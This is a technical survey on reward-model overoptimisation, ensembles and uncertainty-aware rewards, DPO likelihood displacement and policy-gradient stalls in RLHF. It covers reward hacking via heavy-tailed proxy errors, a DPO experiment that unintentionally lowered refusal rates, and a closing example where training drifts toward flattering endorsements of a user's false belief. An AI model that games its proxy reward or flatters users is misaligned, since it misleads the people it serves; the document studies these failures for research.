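Suppose 1% of responses suit a given prompt and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. The ceiling is $2\sigma$ at a KL of 2 nats and rises to $3.9\sigma$ at 7.6 nats, after which a larger KL budget doesn't raise it. With 10 million comparisons and a large enough KL budget, it would reach $4.9\sigma$.

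Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to the ceiling. Their developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once. Without label noise, this reveals the complete ranking. With Bradley-Terry noise, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well when there are many responses. The resulting gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ as $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ grow, which for fixed $p$ is eventually within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling. It can take a very large $M$ to get that close. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give a gain of $1.7\sigma$ and a ceiling of $3.9\sigma$ when the KL budget isn't the constraint.

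### How fast to loosen the KL budget

The practical advice is to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, KL can rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N means about ten times as many candidates. The rule doesn't give a starting level, because $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure from a real dataset, and because reinforcement learning and best-of-N use KL very differently.

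Aouad and colleagues say that a faster-growing budget risks overoptimisation. Their theorem shows only that gains from the extra budget can't exceed the ceiling. In their construction, the proxy score is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score and never falls with harder optimisation. It can fall only if the proxy misestimates that average, as a trained network may.

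The ceiling of the form $\sqrt{\log M}$ also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. If rewards were instead weighted sums of a few known features, as Zhu and colleagues assume, well-chosen comparisons would eventually make the proxy accurate on every response, and there would be no ceiling of this form.

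### Five hundred times the data

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses from a reference policy for each of 1,000 training prompts and divided each set of 600 into 300 pairs. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts and trained each proxy for one pass. They then drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy for each of 128 new prompts and looked for the $N$ at which best-of-N had the highest average gold score.

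They fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to the peak scores of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. They repeated this with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. They also replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which applies the formula for the ideal tilted policy to the 8,192 responses, with the proxy score as the reward. The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) that each curve explains in four of their ten settings.

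| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than $\sqrt M$, but whether it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$ is far less certain. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two in any setting, though $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

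Growth in $\log M$ and growth in $\sqrt{\log M}$ are hard to tell apart because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only 1.4-fold, from 2.5 to 3.6. Over that range, the graph of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ stays within about 4% of the total rise from a straight line. If the two curves agree at both ends of the range, then at 30 million comparisons $\log M$ predicts only about 10% more improvement since 600 than $\sqrt{\log M}$ does. Both imply slow growth, which matters more for planning a dataset than the choice between them.

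A good fit also doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the formula. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalise from other prompts, and the theory represents this generalisation only through $p$. The gold scores weren't exactly normal either, as the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones in all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The formula's fit despite these differences is encouraging, but other mechanisms might produce the same slow growth.

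The design, like that of Gao and colleagues, leaves out human annotators, so it can't detect faults in people's own preferences, such as a taste for confident wrong answers. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, since best-of-N and tilting only select or reweight responses the reference policy has already written. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write responses that would be extremely unlikely to appear among 8,192 draws from the reference policy, and a proxy may be much less accurate on those.

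### When the shape of the error matters

Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and error are both normally distributed, the average gold score rises in fixed proportion to the proxy score. If the error has half the standard deviation of the gold score, selecting responses with a proxy score 1 point above average raises the gold score by 0.8 points on average. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but optimising harder always raises the gold score, so this kind of error can't make the gold score rise and then fall.

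In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. These policies produce responses with enormous errors, but only rarely.

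For example, suppose an error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. A policy could raise the chance of an error above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 10,000, which would raise the average proxy score by about 150 with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same KL could raise the average error by at most 0.08. The policy otherwise responds as before, so its true quality hardly changes.

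With such errors, the normalising sum $Z(x)$ in the ideal tilted policy is infinite for every $\beta$, so no value of $\beta$ gives the penalised objective a maximum. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find these policies. A bounded reward rules them out, but it may also hide real differences between very good responses.

A reward model that reads texts of limited length can only produce a finite range of scores, but very high scores could still matter in practice if they are common enough to justify the KL divergence needed to reach them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored as highly as possible. Using the best one in 1% of responses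 would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the humps. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true quality. In their example, the true quality $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy's error has standard deviation 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But a very high proxy score almost always comes from a large error, and large errors occur only for mediocre responses, so under extreme selection $V$ can't average more than 1. (They give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Gao and colleagues similarly attribute most of the decline they saw to the proxy failing on responses unlike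 its training data.

The first half of the proof by Aouad and colleagues makes no assumption about the proxy. If gold rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the gold reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The shape of the proxy's error determines how much of this maximum gain the policy achieves.

### Ensembles of reward models

If separately trained proxies make different errors, their disagreement can help the optimiser avoid responses that only one of them overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. The researchers ran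 these tests both with clean labels and with 25% of the comparisons mislabelled.

With best-of-N up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by 70–75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented any decline in the gold score. Averaging didn't prevent a decline when the labels were noisy, because one proxy with a large enough error can still raise the average.

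With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed $\beta=0.2$, which kept the policy so close to the reference that it lost much of the possible gain. A small penalty therefore worked well in combination with a more reliable reward, although Gao and colleagues found that a penalty alone didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance from the reference.

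All five proxies learned from the same mislabelled comparisons, so they can share errors and agree on a bad response. Suppose each proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five proxies reduces this to 0.22 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.39 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more proxies cannot bring it below 0.35. PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, trains each model on a separate part of the data, which makes errors more independent. Coste and colleagues trained every proxy on all the data because training on less gave worse proxies. They saw little benefit from adding a fifth proxy.

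The extra computation of running several models may be avoidable. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers. Under PPO, this network reached a gold score similar to that of three separate networks. It needed one pass over the data, while each separate network had three.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

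A reward model can also output a distribution of plausible rewards for each response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single score from such a distribution by letting an adversary make the reward worse, at a cost that grows with the KL divergence from the predicted distribution. The result is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

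and for a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ it equals $m-s^2/(2\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the lowest plausible reward. The three rules of Coste and colleagues are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula.

Suppose one response has a predicted reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\beta=5$, the first scores higher, 1.9 against 1.5. At $\beta=0.5$, its score falls to 1.0 and the second scores higher, with 1.46. If every response to a prompt were equally uncertain, the deduction would be the same for all of them and the policy wouldn't change. The formula therefore helps only if the model's uncertainty estimates correctly distinguish the less reliable predicted rewards from the more reliable ones.

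The normal approximation can be much too conservative when the proxies in an ensemble split into groups with different scores. If eight proxies score a response at 2 and two score it at −1, the exact formula gives about −0.7 at $\beta=0.2$, but the approximation gives −2.6, far below any proxy's score. Small ensembles also give poor variance estimates. With five proxies and normal errors, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of the estimate at about 71%.

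Hahami and colleagues recommend $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ as the default multiple of the variance but report no experiments. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues, the default would be $\lambda=50$, but they used 0.1 in one of their PPO tests and 0.5 for best-of-N. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, and that the adversary's $\beta$ need not equal the policy's. With a difference this large, a developer would be unwise to adopt the default without testing it.

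*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a reward model that estimates a series of quantiles and takes the median as the reward. During policy training, responses with a wide predicted range have less influence on the update. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model but leaves out PPO and DPO, so that differences in policy training don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its comparison can therefore show which models' uncertainty estimates indicate when their rewards are likely to be wrong, but not how much overoptimisation those estimates would prevent.

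## When DPO training lowers the probability of the preferred response

DPO is meant to make preferred responses more likely, but researchers often find that both preferred and rejected responses become less likely during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses.

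DPO training can lower the probability of the preferred response because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives a preferred response A 40%, a rejected response B 40% and a third response C 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on the pair starts at 0.69. If training moves the policy to 20% for A, 2% for B and 78% for C, the loss falls to 0.10, because A is now ten times as likely as B. A policy with about 73% for A, 7% for B and 20% for C has the same loss. C appears in no comparison, so probability can move from A and B to C without changing the loss, as long as the ratio of A to B stays the same.

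A large margin also has to come mostly from lowering the rejected response's probability. A's probability can grow at most 2.5-fold, from 40% to 100%, while B's can shrink by any factor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability.

### One gradient step with shared features

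To see which way training goes, describe each response by a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and let the policy be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$, starting from $\theta=0$. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is $\phi(y)-\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the policy's average feature vector. In the DPO gradient $\bar\phi$ cancels, so a step moves $\theta$ by a positive multiple $\kappa$ of $\phi_w-\phi_l$, the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. To first order, the log-probability of any response $y$ changes by

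$$\kappa\,\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi\big)\cdot\big(\phi_w-\phi_l\big).$$

The log-probability of the preferred response always rises relative to that of the rejected one, by $\kappa\|\phi_w-\phi_l\|^2$. But the preferred response still loses probability if its feature vector has a smaller inner product with $\phi_w-\phi_l$ than the policy's average feature vector does.

Suppose the possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes", and annotators prefer "No" to "Never". One feature measures how affirmative an answer is and the other how emphatic, giving "No" (−1, 0), "Never" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), so training makes the policy more affirmative and less emphatic. "Yes" benefits most. If DPO trains on this single pair with $\beta=1$, the policy passes through these points:

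| DPO loss | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (start) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.53 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 0.02% | 93% |

The two features can express any distribution over the three answers, including one that almost always gives "No" and has a loss close to zero. Gradient descent doesn't reach that distribution because every step goes in the same direction.

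Displacement on a single pair of one-token answers depends on shared features, because "No" would always gain probability if each answer had its own feature. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that one step on an isolated pair worked as intended and hardly affected unrelated responses, but that correlated responses in larger datasets influenced one another.

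### Which pairs cause displacement

Razin and colleagues found the same reversal in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred answer before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest | Some answers that gained |
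|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% | 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% | 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% | 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% | 3% | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

In the last row the fall is harmless, since the answers that gained probability mean the same thing as the preferred response. In the other rows, some of the answers that gained have a different or opposite meaning. The effect also appeared with IPO and without the initial supervised training.

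Their theory covers a single instant of training with a very small learning rate and treats the network's internal representations as free parameters. For one-token answers, it gives a condition much like the one above, in which a token's features are its unembedding, the vector the last layer uses to score it. Displacement is worse when the two answers' unembeddings point in similar directions.

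For longer responses, similarity between hidden embeddings, the network's internal states while it reads a response, matters too. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these states over the preferred and rejected responses, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses gained probability in low-scoring groups and lost it in high-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. Response length may explain part of this. Hidden embeddings usually have positive inner products, so a pair tends to score high when the rejected response is longer.

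Textual similarity was a much poorer guide to displacement. In the UltraFeedback test, edit distance didn't predict which groups would be affected, although Pal and colleagues, according to Razin and colleagues, had attributed displacement in 2024 to pairs separated by only a few edits.

The explanation may still hold for near-identical pairs, such as two worked solutions that differ in one digit. The shared text before that digit cancels out of the gradient. Suppose the next word is the same in both solutions, and the model gives it a probability of 90% after the correct digit and 60% after the wrong one. If the model's internal states at that point are nearly the same in both solutions, DPO pushes the word's score up in proportion to $1-0.9$ and down in proportion to $1-0.6$, so the word becomes less likely even in the correct solution. Displacement is particularly risky in mathematics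 because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two safety-trained models refuse harmful requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from the model itself. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

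DPO training instead made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over a similar one lowered the probability of both and raised the probability of compliant answers. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also reduced the refusal rate.

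### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the preferred response's loss of probability to the downward push on the rejected response. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens in different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes cancel less neatly than they do for one-token answers.

When a gradient step only pushes a word's probability down, it lowers that word's score and raises the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of the other words gains most. This effect is called squeezing. The table gives the result of one large step (of size 2) on a choice between four words with independent scores.

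| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1% |

D had a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down more than halved the probabilities of B and C. If B were the preferred word, it would need a strong upward push just to keep its probability unchanged. Pushing down A instead frees probability for the other words.

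In experiments with language models, Ren and Sutherland found that DPO lowered the probability of every response they tracked, including variants of the preferred and rejected responses. The probabilities fell more steeply after longer supervised training, which makes the distribution more peaked. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may also explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to downward updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises such curvature.

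This account is a reason to use on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained, because a sampled rejected response is unlikely to be as improbable as D. But the data that lowered refusal rates were also on-policy. When Razin and colleagues trained on responses from a range of other models with human labels, the preferred responses gained probability and refusal rates didn't drop. On-policy sampling can reduce squeezing, but it also tends to produce pairs that are too similar.

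### Rankings that training leaves wrong

Displacement concerns the preferred response's own probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) instead compare that probability with the rejected response's. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Unlike contextual preference accuracy, it doesn't subtract how much the reference policy already favoured one response over the other.

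They tested public models on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, and calculated the accuracy that exact optimisation on the same data would reach. This ideal accuracy depends on $\beta$, so the table gives its median over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
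| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures are below 50% partly because preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. The ideal also assumes a model trained on these particular preferences, and the public models may never have been, so the gap of 19 to 59 points isn't purely due to poor optimisation.

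Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and checked how the models ranked the training pairs. In one Pythia run, when the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

A simple identity explains how the loss can fall without correcting them. If the reference policy's log-odds favour the rejected response by $c$, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at most

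$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.60 for $c=2$, to 0.31 for $c=10$ and to 0.007 for $c=50$. In long responses, $c$ can easily be large. For two responses of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.05 nats per token gives $c=10$. If training stops when the loss on that pair is 0.60, training has moved the log-odds by only about 2 of the 10 nats needed.

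The weakening gradient that Yang and colleagues blame matters mainly when the reference is badly wrong. The gradient's weight starts at 0.5, and when the ranking flips it is still 0.27 for $c=10$ but only 0.007 for $c=50$.

A model can get better at ranking responses while its own answers get worse. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept improving but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining.

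### The minimiser, the path and the stopping time

Some wrong rankings would survive perfect optimisation. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and $\beta=0.1$. With unlimited data, the exact minimiser shifts the log-odds by about 14, which corrects the ranking if $c=10$ but not if $c=20$. When $c=10$, an uncorrected ranking is therefore due to where training stopped, and when $c=20$ it is a property of the objective. (The infinite log-odds of a single recorded verdict would eventually reverse both.)

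A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be correct. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 3. With $\beta=1$, the ideal tilted policy lowers the first response's probability from 33% to 11% because the third is much better, even though people prefer the first to the second. If the policy class is too small, the exact minimiser can also lower the probability of the best response, as Gopalan and colleagues showed.

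When the third response appears in no comparison, the loss doesn't determine its probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective whose KL penalty covers only the compared responses. If some uncompared response has a reward at least as high as theirs, every optimum of this objective cuts each compared response to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The theorem shows that displaced policies can be optimal for an objective consistent with the loss, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. In the "No" and "Never" example, the result depends on the optimisation path and on when training stops, since the probability of "No" peaks at 71% before it collapses.

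The supervised training that precedes DPO is another cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. If these responses are distributed like the reference policy's own output, their average log-probability changes by $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. The argument applies when supervised training has already fitted the preferred responses perfectly. Otherwise DPO can raise their likelihood, as when a policy that starts at 50/50 moves to 60/40 in favour of the preferred response.

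### Ways to limit displacement

Developers may not always need a remedy. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. In the refusal experiment, where displacement did cause harm, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. Their main comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, so some of the benefit might come from training on less data.

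Adding a supervised term to the loss, as RPO does, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. The term's gradient always pushes up the preferred response's log-probability, in the feature model by an amount proportional to $\|\phi_w-\bar\phi\|^2$. However, Rashidinejad and Tian's tests showed that adding the term doesn't reliably produce better answers.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis that extends the squeezing analysis, recommends raising the probability of rejected responses before DPO begins by including them in the supervised training data. This slows the model's later loss of confidence in other responses.

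Pipano and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, SquaredPO, in effect divides $\beta$ by the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting probability, so the penalty strengthens as the probability falls. With $\beta=1$ and the preferred response's probability unchanged, DPO reaches a loss of 0.10 only when the rejected response has fallen to 10% of its starting probability. SquaredPO reaches the same loss at 40%, so the rejected response's probability has to fall much less. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summarisation data, 99.99% of the preferred responses whose probability had fallen kept falling under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO.

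Reducing the downward push may weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the upward and downward parts of DPO separately and found that, later in training, the downward part influenced behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this part may help DPO generalise better than supervised training.

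## Policy-gradient training that stops short of the ideal policy

Reinforcement learning can fail to reach its exact optimum, the ideal tilted policy, because it learns only from responses it samples. This is a simpler cause than the one in DPO, where the path gradient descent takes can keep training from reaching the population minimiser.

Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, its reward is 3 points above that of every other response, and $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal tilted policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, so all the other responses together have about one ten-millionth of the probability. But a training run that draws 1,000 responses to the prompt has only a 0.1% chance of sampling this one.

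### Learning from sampled responses

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the parameters to make the better of the sampled responses more likely. Let $V$ be the policy's average reward on a prompt. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $V$ from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. The difference $A=r-V$ is called the advantage. REINFORCE, the simplest method, estimates the average gradient from a batch of samples and takes a step.

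PPO reuses each batch for several steps. If $\rho$ is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced it, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$, raising a good response's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the same clipping. It estimates $V$ as the average score of several responses to the same prompt and usually divides the advantage by the standard deviation of those scores.

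With clipping, one lucky draw isn't enough to make a rare response common. When PPO samples the one-in-a-million response, it raises the probability to about 1.2 in a million, so sampling it again takes about 830,000 more draws on average. If the probability rises by 20% each time, the response needs about 6 million draws to become common.

The calculation treats each response separately, which a neural network doesn't do. Suppose one response in 100 has a somewhat higher reward. A policy that favours such responses produces a still better kind once in 100 draws, and a policy that favours that kind produces the best response once in 100 draws. The best response is then just as rare under the reference policy, but training can reach it in about 1,800 draws. How far training gets therefore depends on whether the intermediate responses also have higher rewards, which the formula for the ideal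 tilted policy doesn't show.

### Why small reward differences stall training

More samples wouldn't fully solve the problem. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the gradient gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\|\;\le\;\mathrm{SD}_{\pi_\theta}(r)\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

If the policy's responses all score about the same, the standard deviation on the right is small and the gradient nearly vanishes, however much better some rare response may be. In the opening example, the standard deviation is 0.003. The KL penalty doesn't help, since its gradient is zero when training starts at the reference policy. Even with exact gradients, a separate parameter for each response and a learning rate of 0.1, the best response would need over three million updates to reach a probability of 50%.

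*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for language models and extends it to PPO. That bound uses the standard deviation to the power 2/3 instead of the first power used above, so it is looser when the standard deviation is small.

They also tested whether the vanishing gradient does harm even without poor sampling. They trained small networks on classification tasks and gave each example several acceptable labels. They then rewarded only one label per example, which for some examples was a label the network had never learned to produce. With so few labels, they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made almost no progress on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

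Raising the learning rate to compensate also enlarges the updates from every other prompt. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered the reward to between 0.01 and 0.05. Adding a supervised phase before PPO raised it to 0.54, and a supervised phase with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps kept 96% of that reward. The rewards in these experiments were mostly task metrics, and the models were small.

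GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it. But if a group of samples doesn't include the better response, the division only enlarges the differences among the ordinary responses.

### A perfect ranking and a slower policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how large the reward differences are, but the gradient depends on their size.

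Suppose a policy writes response A half the time, B half the time and C almost never, and the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −1, which matches the true order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.1 and no KL penalty, the policy gives A a probability of 90% after about 66 updates with the inaccurate model and about 6,600 with the accurate one. Rescaling the scores to the same range wouldn't close the gap, because almost all of the accurate model's range lies between B and C, and the policy hardly ever writes C.

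Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or learned, by a fixed amount is at least of order $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

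The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the initial policy. The researchers trained five reward models on data that differed in how many prompts had comparisons between the policy's own responses. The remaining prompts had comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They built a sixth reward model by compressing the differences in the true reward without changing its ranking. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained a policy on each with RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE, using three runs of six passes over the prompts.

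| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
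| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward directly. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could fall.

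After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers created specifically to have high accuracy and low variance. They note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain.

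A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The best reward model varied with the policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. So a developer can't choose a reward model by variance alone either. Best-of-N avoids the problem, since it uses only the ranking, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

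### Losing a good response on the way

A good response can also start out common and become rare during training. Suppose a user states a false belief. The policy gives a correction one time in six and a flattering endorsement 60% of the time, and spreads the rest thinly over many useless replies. A learned reward scores the correction 1, the endorsement 0.9 and everything else 0. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the correction.

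Gradient ascent at first shifts probability from the correction to the endorsement. Both answers score above average, but the gradient raises each in proportion to its current probability, so the endorsement, which starts out more probable, gains faster. With exact gradients, a separate parameter for each reply and a learning rate of 0.1, the correction falls below 2% within 3,000 updates and stays there for several thousand more. The average reward rises throughout this period, from 0.71 to about 0.90, so the training curve looks as if training succeeded and then levelled off.

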